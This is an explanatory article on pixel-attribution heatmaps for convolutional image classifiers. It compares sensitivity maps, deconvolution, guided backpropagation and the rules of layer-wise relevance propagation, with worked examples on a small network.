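# Relevance Propagation, Sensitivity Maps and Deconvolution: Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional Networks

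## What is a heatmap of a network's decision supposed to show?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each category in its training data. It was the standard tool for image recognition through the 2010s and is still used for much of that work. The network learns from labelled photographs, often more than a million, rather than from rules written by engineers. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the right category tends to get the highest score. The trained network can be very accurate, but the scores alone don't show which parts of a photograph produced them.

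A heatmap assigns a number to each pixel of an image, meant to show that pixel's role in one of the network's output scores. Software usually displays these numbers as colours over the image. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, count heatmaps among the most common ways to present an explanation. They add that practitioners can interpret the same map differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

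Sensitivity maps, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are three families of methods that compute such a map in a single backward pass through the network. Their maps of the same image can look very different, partly because their inventors were not all trying to answer the same question.

### One image's path through a network

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network that is typical of the period. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 for each of the three colours, that the network slides across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the matching weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where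 the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so its sums form a feature map, a grid that shows where in the image the pattern occurs.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative response with zero. Max-pooling shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. After a further step that evens out contrast, 96 maps of 55 by 55 values remain. Four more convolutional layers each process the maps from the layer below in a similar way, and their filters respond to increasingly complex patterns: corners and colour edges in the second layer, meshes and other textures in the third, dogs' faces in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the fifth. By then the photograph has become 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers.

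The network ends with dense layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before. The last dense layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Heatmap methods generally start from a logit. A probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores to generate images typical of a class.

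Some notation, close to that of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, will save words later. The activation $a_i$ is the number that unit $i$ puts out, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. Their product, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, is the contribution of $i$ to $j$. Unit $j$ sums its contributions, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias) and applies the ReLU:

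$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Suppose a unit without bias receives activations of 2 and 1 through weights of 3 and −4. The contributions are 6 and −4, so the unit outputs 2. If the second weight were −7, the sum would be −1 and the output would be zero. Convolutional layers use the same formula, except that each unit connects to only one patch and shares its weights with its neighbours. The image is $x$, a pixel value is $x_p$, and the logit under study is $f(x)$.

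### Which change would alter the score, and what makes up the score?

A heatmap may be meant to show which small change to the image would most alter the score $f(x)$, or how much each part of the image contributes to that score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, phrase these questions for a car detector as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?" The two questions can have opposite answers, even for a linear model.

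In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f(x) = \sum_p w_p x_p$. If pixel $p$ increases by some amount, the score changes by $w_p$ times that amount, so the sensitivity is $w_p$. The pixel's contribution to the current score is $w_p x_p$, and these contributions add up to $f(x)$.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second.

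| Investment | Sensitivity ($w$) | Amount ($x$) | Contribution ($w \cdot x$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.05 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| Second | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

An extra dollar is better spent on the second investment, where it returns almost ten times as much as in the first. But the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000. The two columns therefore rank the investments in opposite order, though both are correct.

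Both camps start from the same linear model. Simonyan and colleagues took the magnitude of each weight as the importance of its pixel, and extended this to deep networks by replacing $w$ with the gradient, the list of slopes of $f$ with respect to every pixel. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) reply in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image, so relevance must also depend on $x_p$. Sensitivity maps also usually show magnitudes, which makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted signed scores in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, with positive values for pixels that support the class, negative values for pixels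 that count against it, and a total close to $f(x)$. They also point out that the gradient at $x$ has no direct relationship to the value of $f$ at $x$. In the linear case, for example, every image has the same gradient whatever its score.

Two examples illustrate the idea, though they prove less than they may seem to. In a photograph of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on the empty street, and they suggested that motorbike-like shapes placed there would raise the score. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. They argue that a sensitivity map would mark the flowers, since changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster, even though yellow flowers are no sign of a rooster. But a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and uncovering more of the rooster is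 a large change. The rooster example shows why someone might not want to ask about changes at all, but it is weak evidence about where gradients are large.

These critics of sensitivity maps also developed LRP, but Ancona and colleagues, who did not, make the same distinction, calling the two kinds of answer local and global attribution. Local attribution suits someone who wants to change the output, such as an attacker looking for the smallest alteration that fools the network. Global attribution measures the effect of a feature's presence, which is usually what people want from an explanation.

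Measuring contributions, however, requires a reference point. In the linear model, a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight, and whether zero means black or average grey depends on how the engineers scaled the images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) treats importance as meaningful only relative to what is missing, and so compares the image with an uninformative one, such as an all-black canvas. Bach and colleagues used the points where $f = 0$, at which a yes-or-no classifier is undecided, as their neutral state. Samek and colleagues conceded in 2015 that $f = 0$ is not necessarily the point of greatest doubt in a network that chooses among many classes.

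The choice of reference can change how credit is divided among the features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1) and divide the credit by adding up slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. If the reference is (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. If it is (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it, because only that feature changes. Both results are valid. The gradient at a point doesn't require a reference, which is an advantage of the sensitivity question, whether or not one finds that question useful.

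Someone may also ask "Why Husky?" or "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) builds this distinction into its classification of heatmaps and finds that there is still no consensus on what such maps are for.

### One bicycle or bicycles in general

People can also confuse what distinguishes a class on average with what produced the score of one photograph. In an example from Samek and colleagues, wheels and a handlebar may distinguish bicycles from other things on average. But if something hides them in a particular photograph and the network still gives the right answer, wheels can't explain that score. It must have come from something else, perhaps the frame or the cyclist.

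Simonyan and colleagues produced class images by starting from a blank input and adjusting its pixels, with a penalty on large values, until the logit for one class was high. The resulting image shows what the network responds to for that class in general, not in any particular photograph. Montavon and colleagues call this kind of picture an "interpretation" and reserve "explanation" for the features of a given example that contributed to its decision. A heatmap should be an explanation in this sense. The weights of the linear model are not enough to explain a decision, since $w$ is the same for a bicycle with visible wheels and a bicycle without. In a deep network, the gradient does vary from image to image, because different images activate different ReLUs.

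### Where the methods came from

All three families appeared within about two years. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus published deconvolution as a way to see which pattern in an image had excited a hidden feature map; later users of the method started from class scores instead. They adapted the "deconvolutional network", which had been introduced two years earlier to learn features rather than to inspect a trained network. Later in 2013 Simonyan and colleagues introduced the sensitivity map for large image classifiers, noting that others had used a similar technique with Bayesian classifiers in 2010. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues added guided backpropagation, which is derived from deconvolution, in 2014. In July 2015 Bach and colleagues published LRP, which redistributes the output score backward layer by layer, in proportion to the contributions $z_{ij}$. The first direct comparison of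 the three families followed in the same year, and all five of its authors had also co-written the LRP paper.

Several other methods explain single images. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus proposed alongside deconvolution, slides a grey square over the image and records how the class probability falls. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face but not its ball changed the top label to "tennis ball". Class activation maps weight each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its importance for the class, then add them up into a coarse map of regions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight path from a reference image and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Shapley-value methods, which come from game theory, credit each feature with the average change it makes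 to the score when features are added to the image in random order. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

### Why the eye is a poor judge

Samek and colleagues argue that a heatmap should show whatever drives the classifier's score. In their words, it "always represents the classifier's view", which need not match human intuition or the outline of the object. The map that traces the object most neatly is therefore not necessarily the best one, though people usually choose it. In their example of a handwritten 3, a map that highlights the whole digit explains little, because an 8 or a 9 contains much the same strokes. The horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have ink, distinguish the 3, so a good heatmap may put weight on blank paper. A poor classifier should get a poor-looking heatmap, and a random classifier should get a random one.

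A network's decision can depend on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Using LRP on the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection, Samek and colleagues compared the relevance outside the box around each object with the relevance inside it. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the context played a much larger part for chairs and sofas. If the LRP maps are correct, the network used this context, though a viewer could easily take the relevance there for noise. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a heatmap method for models that answer questions about pictures, reports a similar case in which the model answered correctly and the map marked the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had attended to the players.

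Even when a network's outputs match people's judgements, its heatmaps may not identify the cues people used. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, fitted several vision networks to predict how authentic people judged images to be. The networks predicted these judgements well, but their heatmaps did not identify the cues behind them.

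When a heatmap looks odd, the network or the heatmap method may be at fault, and Ancona and colleagues note how hard it is to tell which. They add that people favour maps that match their expectations, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network better. They compared two methods on a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, which seems sensible, while occlusion gave a more scattered map. But when they deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them, occlusion's first pixels changed the network's score more, and Integrated Gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions. Viewers could not have learned from the maps alone that each method was better for a different purpose.

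Heatmaps are hard to judge by eye because they can resemble the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without any training or access to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared the heatmaps of several methods with the output of an edge detector and found some of them strikingly similar. Edge detectors can even highlight features that seem relevant to the predicted class, because objects have edges.

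## How do sensitivity maps and deconvolution work?

Sensitivity maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all start with an ordinary run of the network on the photograph. The computer then puts a signal of 1 on the chosen logit and 0 on all the others, and passes the signal back layer by layer until every pixel value has received a number. The three methods treat filters, dense layers and pooling the same way and differ only in what they do at a ReLU, but that difference greatly changes the resulting picture.

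### Going down through the layers

For the sensitivity map, the backward signal $g_j$ that arrives at unit $j$ is a derivative, the rate at which the score $f$ would rise if the activation $a_j$ rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, finds these rates for all units in one pass. It multiplies the slopes along each path from a unit to the score and adds up the products.

On the way down, unit $i$ adds up the signals from the units above it, multiplied by the same weights that the network uses on the way up:

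$$g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde g_j$$

Here $\tilde g_j$ is what remains of $g_j$ after it passes the ReLU of unit $j$. In a convolutional layer, we compute the sum by sliding each filter, flipped vertically and horizontally, over the map of signals. The formula contains weights but no activations or bias, so this step is the same for every photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, attribute this to linearity, because a linear layer has the same slopes everywhere and reversing it requires no information about the image.

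Passing a signal backward through max-pooling requires knowing where each maximum was. Suppose a neighbourhood holds the values 1, 5 and 2, so pooling keeps the 5. A tiny change to the 1 or the 2 does not affect the result, so the whole backward signal goes to the position of the 5 and the other two positions get zero. Zeiler and Fergus arrived at the same rule by trying to undo the pooling. This is impossible to do exactly because the smaller values are gone, so they approximated it by recording the positions of the maxima, which they called "switches".

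The remaining operation is the ReLU. Unit $j$ computes the sum $s_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ before its ReLU and is active when $s_j$ is positive.

| Method | Signal that continues below the ReLU ($\tilde g_j$) | What the rule checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | $g_j$ if $s_j > 0$, otherwise 0 | Did the image activate the unit? |
| Deconvolution | $g_j$ if $g_j > 0$, otherwise 0 | Is the signal from above positive? |
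| Guided backpropagation | $g_j$ if $s_j > 0$ and $g_j > 0$, otherwise 0 | Both |

The first rule follows from calculus. An inactive unit's output stays at zero after a tiny change to the image, so lower layers cannot affect the score through it. The second rule comes from reconstruction. A ReLU never produces a negative activation, so Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed feature maps to have no negative values either, and they applied a ReLU to the backward signal. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined both rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They dropped negative signals because these belong to units that reduce the activation under study.

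Simonyan and colleagues compared sensitivity maps and deconvolution layer by layer in 2013 and found that they are the same computation apart from the ReLU. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) write these two methods and guided backpropagation as one formula with different settings for the ReLU. Sensitivity maps and deconvolution also differ slightly in some older networks that even out contrast between feature maps. Deconvolution passes the signal through that step unchanged, whereas the gradient uses the step's derivative. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both and saw little difference in the pictures.

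The methods are similar enough that software can share most of the code between them. According to the documentation page *Deconvolution* for Captum, a library of explanation tools, the library computes an ordinary gradient and overrides only the ReLU step. In Captum's source code, a single flag separates deconvolution from guided backpropagation. According to the documentation, the override works only if the programmer has defined every ReLU as a separate module of the network. Otherwise the library leaves the gradient unchanged, and someone could publish an ordinary sensitivity map as deconvolution.

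### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units, one output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$$

$$f = h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3$$

For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the sums before the ReLU are 3, 1 and −1, so the hidden units output 3, 1 and 0, and the score is $3 - 1 + 0 = 2$. On the way back, the three hidden units receive signals of 1, −1 and 2, which are the weights of the output unit. These signals are the same for each method, but the methods process them differently from there.

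| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Result for $x_1$ | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum before the ReLU | 3 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Signal from the output | 1 | −1 | 2 | | |
| Signal kept by the gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Signal kept by deconvolution | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal kept by guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient drops the signal at $h_3$ because $h_3$ is inactive. The first input feeds $h_1$ and $h_2$ with a weight of 1 each, so its gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$. The second feeds them with weights of 1 and −1, so its gradient is $1 + 1 = 2$. Small changes to the inputs confirm both values. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by the same amount, so the score stays at 2. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the score to 2.2.

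Deconvolution drops the signal at $h_2$ because it is negative, and keeps the 2 at $h_3$ although that unit is switched off. The first input feeds $h_3$ with a weight of −1 and receives $1 - 2 = -1$. The second receives $1 + 2 = 3$. So the first input ends up with a negative value purely because of $h_3$, a unit that added nothing to the score. (Negative numbers can still appear at the inputs, because the method rectifies the signal at the ReLUs and not at the pixels.)

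Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal at $h_1$, which depends equally on both inputs, so each gets 1. This is the exact gradient of $h_1$, but not of $f$. The first input gets 1 even though small changes to it don't affect the score, because the method discards the signal at $h_2$, the unit that cancels this input's effect. Raising $x_2$ increases the score partly by shrinking $h_2$, which counts against the score. Guided backpropagation misses this contribution because it blocks the negative signal at $h_2$, so the second input gets 1 instead of 2. A rule that removes negative signals at every layer can therefore remove evidence for a class as well as evidence against it.

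### From the gradient to a sensitivity map

The gradient gives each pixel three numbers, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude. If the numbers for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel gets 0.5. Samek and colleagues also tried the Euclidean length of the three numbers, which is about 0.55 here. They applied the same two options to deconvolution. Both options discard the sign, so the map doesn't show whether more green would raise or lower the score.

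Even if a sensitivity map kept the gradient's sign, it would not show which pixels are evidence for or against the class. Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient at each pixel gives a direction in colour space in which the score increases. A region could be strong evidence for a car and still have a negative gradient for red, if a slightly less red car would score higher.

The gradient's great strength is that it describes the function the network actually computes. Simonyan and colleagues introduced it as an approximation, since a linear model with the gradient as its weights behaves much like the network near a given image. For a ReLU network, the match is exact within a certain region. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) notes that such a network is linear until some unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) proves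 a version of this for inputs along a line. The signs of the internal activations determine the gradient, so it stays constant until a sign changes. With max-pooling, the positions of the maxima must also stay the same.

In the small network, the score equals $2x_2$ wherever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ and their sum is positive. The gradient (0, 2) is therefore exact at both (2, 1) and (200, 100). Neither of the other methods has this kind of guarantee. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who studied a family of backward passes, conclude that only the gradient has an immediate interpretation.

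The guarantee is more useful when the region is larger. If $x_2$ grows past $x_1$ in the small network, $h_2$ switches off, $h_3$ switches on, and the gradient jumps from (0, 2) to (−1, 3), although the score itself doesn't jump. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* cites experiments in which the number of linear regions grew as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With about 150,000 inputs, there could be an enormous number of regions, and the gradient of a photograph may be exact only for changes too small to see. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) aims to make derivatives stable over larger regions, and cites the instability of gradient-based explanations as one motive.

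Sensitivity maps contain usable information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph and averaged the maps. They took the pixels in the top 5 percent of the averaged map as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30 percent as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program used these colours to outline the object. In a 2013 object localisation contest, this method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner failed on 29.9 percent but had trained on the task, while Simonyan and colleagues used a network trained only on image labels. Their entry from the year before, which used training data on object positions, failed on 50.0 percent.

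The segmentation program accounts for part of this result, as a later test shows. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a similar procedure on 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, and included a control that replaced the heatmap with a fixed blob. They measured the area shared by the computed and true outlines as a percentage of the total area the two cover. With the network AlexNet, the gradient reached 57.1 percent, a version of guided backpropagation 55.6 and deconvolution 48.3. The blob, which contains no information about the photograph, reached 46.3, so the gradient added about eleven points and deconvolution only two.

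Sensitivity maps are still standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents them before other heatmap methods and warns that raw maps tend to be noisy.

### What deconvolution was built to show

Zeiler and Fergus built deconvolution to find out what excites a hidden unit. This is hard to see above the first layer because filters in higher layers don't apply directly to pixels. They picked one activation in a hidden feature map, set all others in that layer to zero and ran the backward pass from there. They started from the activation's own value instead of 1, which only makes the whole picture brighter or darker. For each feature map, they did this for the nine strongest activations they found in a large set of photographs, and printed the results beside the matching patches of the originals.

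The method is most useful when patches and reconstructions are compared. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in the background of each patch rather than the objects in front of it. The patches alone would probably not have revealed this.

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus build a better network. They inspected the leading design of 2012 and found that its first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second layer, which they could view only through deconvolution, showed artefacts that they traced to the large steps the first filters took across the image. They shrank the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the steps from four pixels to two. The new network's top five labels missed the right one for 16.5 percent of validation images,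 down from 18.1 percent in their copy of the old design. This is good evidence that the pictures are useful for diagnosis, although the first-layer filters were visible without deconvolution. It is little evidence about whether the brightness of a given pixel is correct.

As a more direct check, Zeiler and Fergus occluded parts of each photograph with a grey square. The activity of the strongest feature map dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that appeared in the reconstruction. They took this as validation of their other visualizations too, although they showed the test for only three photographs.

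Deconvolution has a weakness when used to explain a class score, because the image can affect the result only through the choice of the output, the strength of the starting signal and the pooling positions. The filtering step doesn't depend on the image, and neither does the ReLU step, which depends only on the signal from the layer above. In a network without pooling, every image therefore produces the same map for a given class, except perhaps for its overall brightness.

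The small network has no pooling, so deconvolution gives the same result for every input. For the input (1, 2), the hidden units output 3, 0 and 1, and the score is 5. The gradient is now (−1, 3), because different units are active. Deconvolution also gives (−1, 3), as it did for (2, 1).

Samek and colleagues showed the same thing in 2015 with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a network without pooling from Bach and colleagues, whose ReLU networks for these digits had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each. For several images of a digit, they computed maps for the class "3" and for the class "9". The LRP relevance maps followed each digit, so when a digit was slightly tilted, the highlighted strokes were too. The deconvolution maps depended only on the weights and did not change with the individual digit. They also contained no usable evidence against a class,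 such as the missing stroke that would have closed the loop of a 9.

This demonstration isolates the part of the method that makes a map specific to one image. It is hardly a fair test of deconvolution for its original purpose, since Zeiler and Fergus designed it for networks with max-pooling. Pooling positions record where the strongest response in a neighbourhood was, but not how strong it was. Samek and colleagues object that a highly active unit should receive a larger share of the signal than a barely active one. The objection applies equally to the gradient, which uses the same filtering rule.

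### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues encountered the pooling problem because they had replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer whose filters move two pixels at a time. This hardly reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs used to train most of these networks, their network's top label was wrong 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 40.7 percent for a well-known network with pooling and six times as many parameters.

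Without pooling, the backward pass of deconvolution doesn't depend on any image, so it should show what a unit has learned in general. It produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues explain that units in the higher layers respond to many different arrangements of an object, so no single picture can represent what activates them. The backward pass needs a particular image to determine which arrangement to show. Without pooling positions to provide this information, they used the pattern of active ReLUs.

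To compare the methods, they replaced the two-pixel steps in the trained network with max-pooling, which gave deconvolution the positions it uses. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without these positions, while deconvolution "fails completely" without them. Adding pooling to a network trained without it might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network that had used pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs, a bird and a saxophone, and also found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures. Both groups judged the pictures by eye.

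Researchers still use the method, both on photographs and on other kinds of data. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to mark the parts of a signal that support a diagnosis. The method is appealing there because the map depends on the individual recording, requires no pooling layers and leaves out all values that arrive with a negative sign.

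Mahendran and Vedaldi tested which parts of the methods make the pictures sharp. They combined two ways of reversing the pooling (using the recorded positions, or always placing the signal in the centre of the neighbourhood) with four ways of reversing the ReLU, and tried all eight combinations on a picture of a trilobite. The edges of the fossil appeared only when the backward signal went through a ReLU. Also checking which units had been active made the picture sharper, while using the recorded pooling positions improved it only slightly. Even with every signal placed in the centre, they considered the picture from guided backpropagation arguably crisper than the one from ordinary deconvolution. The clean outlines therefore come mainly from discarding negative signals, which is not part of computing the derivative of the score. Nie and colleagues later proved that under certain conditions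 guided backpropagation approximately redraws the input image.

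## How does relevance propagation work, and how do its rules differ?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts its backward pass with the value of the logit instead of a signal of 1. If a network gives "car" a score of 12, LRP divides the 12 points among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues until every pixel has a share of the score. LRP has several rules for dividing the score, and they can rank the same pixels in opposite order.

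### Conservation and the proportional rule

Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints rather than by a single formula. Each unit $j$ holds a relevance $R_j$, which it hands down in portions to the units that feed it. The portions that leave a unit must add up to its relevance, and the portions that arrive at a unit make up its relevance in turn. The total therefore stays the same in every layer, down to the pixels $p$:

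$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

This property, called conservation, ties the map to the score, but it is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that a method can satisfy it by giving every pixel an equal share, or by giving the whole score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues had a subtler counterexample, in which a linear model's score is divided in proportion to the magnitudes of the contributions. If the contributions are 6 and −4, the score is 2 and the inputs get 1.2 and 0.8. The total is right, but the second input looks like evidence for the class when it is evidence against it.

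Their basic rule avoids this by using the signed contributions. Unit $i$ receives a share of $R_j$ equal to its share of the sum $s_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ that unit $j$ computed on the way up:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j}\, R_j$$

This rule is now usually called LRP-0. A unit gets a large share if it was strongly active and its connection has a large weight, so the result depends on both the image and the network. ReLUs need no separate step, because the relevance of a unit's output passes unchanged to the sum of its weighted inputs.

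In the small network from the previous section, the input (2, 1) gives hidden activations of 3, 1 and 0 and a score of $3 - 1 + 0 = 2$. Each hidden unit's relevance is its contribution to the score, so the three relevances are 3, −1 and 0. Unit $h_1$ received 2 from the first input and 1 from the second, so it passes down its relevance of 3 as 2 and 1. Unit $h_2$ received 2 and −1, which add up to 1. Its relevance is −1, so the signs flip and it passes down −2 and 1. The first input's relevance is therefore $2 - 2 = 0$ and the second's is $1 + 1 = 2$.

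The second input thus gets one point of relevance for lowering $h_2$, a unit that counts against the class. Guided backpropagation left out that contribution. The result (0, 2) equals the gradient multiplied by the input, as expected for a ReLU network without biases.

### Five ways to change the shares

LRP-0 can spread large relevances of opposite sign through the map even when they come from a unit that barely matters. For example, if a unit's contributions are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, so LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into portions of 100 and −99. The other rules change the fraction $z_{ij}/s_j$ to prevent this or to suit a particular kind of layer. In the table, a superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number, and each sum runs over all the inputs of unit $j$.

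| Rule | Fraction of $R_j$ that goes to input $i$ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{s_j}$ | Follow the contributions exactly |
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}$ | Damp units whose contributions are weak or cancel |
| αβ rule | $\alpha\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+} - \beta\dfrac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_i z_{ij}^-}$ | Set the weight of positive and negative evidence |
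| z+ rule | $\dfrac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_i z_{ij}^+}$ | Use positive contributions only |
| LRP-γ | $\dfrac{a_i(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_i a_i(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}$ | Favour positive contributions without dropping the others |
| Bounded pixels | $\dfrac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_i (x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-)}$ | Handle pixel values between $l_i$ and $u_i$ |

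LRP-ε gives up some conservation in exchange for stability. With ε = 1, the denominator at the output of the small network grows from 2 to 3, so $h_1$ receives 2 and $h_2$ receives −2/3. After the next layer, the inputs receive 1/3 and 5/6, a total of 7/6. The ε terms absorb the other 5/6, about 42 percent of the original score of 2.

A larger ε also changes the inputs' relative relevance. With ε = 100, almost the entire score disappears, and the two inputs receive nearly equal parts of what is left, whereas the ratio was 0 to 2 under LRP-0. Software usually rescales the colours, so a viewer would see a different map but would not notice the lost relevance. Whether a given ε is large depends on the size of the sums in the network, so a value from one paper may have a quite different effect in another network. In 2015 Samek and colleagues used both 0.01 and 100.

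Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ rule to stabilise the shares without losing relevance. Positive contributions receive α times the unit's relevance, and negative contributions receive −β times it. When α − β = 1, the two portions should add up to the original amount. The usual settings are α2β1 and α1β0, and α1β0 is the same as the z+ rule when activations are not negative.

The sign of β differs between papers. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign between the two terms and required α + β = 1. Samek and colleagues did the same in 2015, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same setting as α2β1 here. Montavon and colleagues put a minus sign between the terms that same year.

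In the small network, α2β1 doesn't conserve relevance. The output has one positive and one negative contribution, so $h_1$ gets 4 and $h_2$ gets −2, which still add up to 2. But both of $h_1$'s inputs contribute positively, so they share twice its relevance, 8, and there is no negative contribution to subtract 4. The inputs end up with 4/3 and 14/3, which add up to 6 instead of 2. Without biases, α2β1 conserves relevance exactly only if every unit that holds relevance has both positive and negative contributions. The z+ rule requires only a positive one, which every active unit without a positive bias has. Units in image networks usually have many inputs and weights of both signs, so the problem is probably less common there than in a network with two inputs.

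With the z+ rule, $h_1$ gets the whole score because it alone contributes positively, and it passes 4/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second. These values add up to the score and neither is negative, but the first input gets the larger share, whereas LRP-0 gives it nothing.

Montavon, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP-γ in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a 2019 overview chapter, as a compromise between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows.

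| Rule in both layers | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 12/5 | −2/5 | 16/15 | 14/15 | 2 |
| z+ rule | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| α2β1 | 4 | −2 | 4/3 | 14/3 | 6 |

The αβ, z+ and γ rules assume that a layer's inputs are not negative. ReLU activations satisfy this, but pixels often do not, because engineers commonly subtract an average from each image. The rule for bounded pixels therefore measures each pixel from the end of its range that would lower the unit's sum the most, which is the lowest value $l_i$ for a positive weight and the highest value $u_i$ for a negative one. If the two inputs of the small network could range from −1 to 3, and $h_1$ had 2 points of relevance, the first input would be 3 above its minimum and the second 2 above, so they would get 6/5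 and 4/5 points. A pixel with the value zero can receive relevance under this rule, but not under LRP-0.

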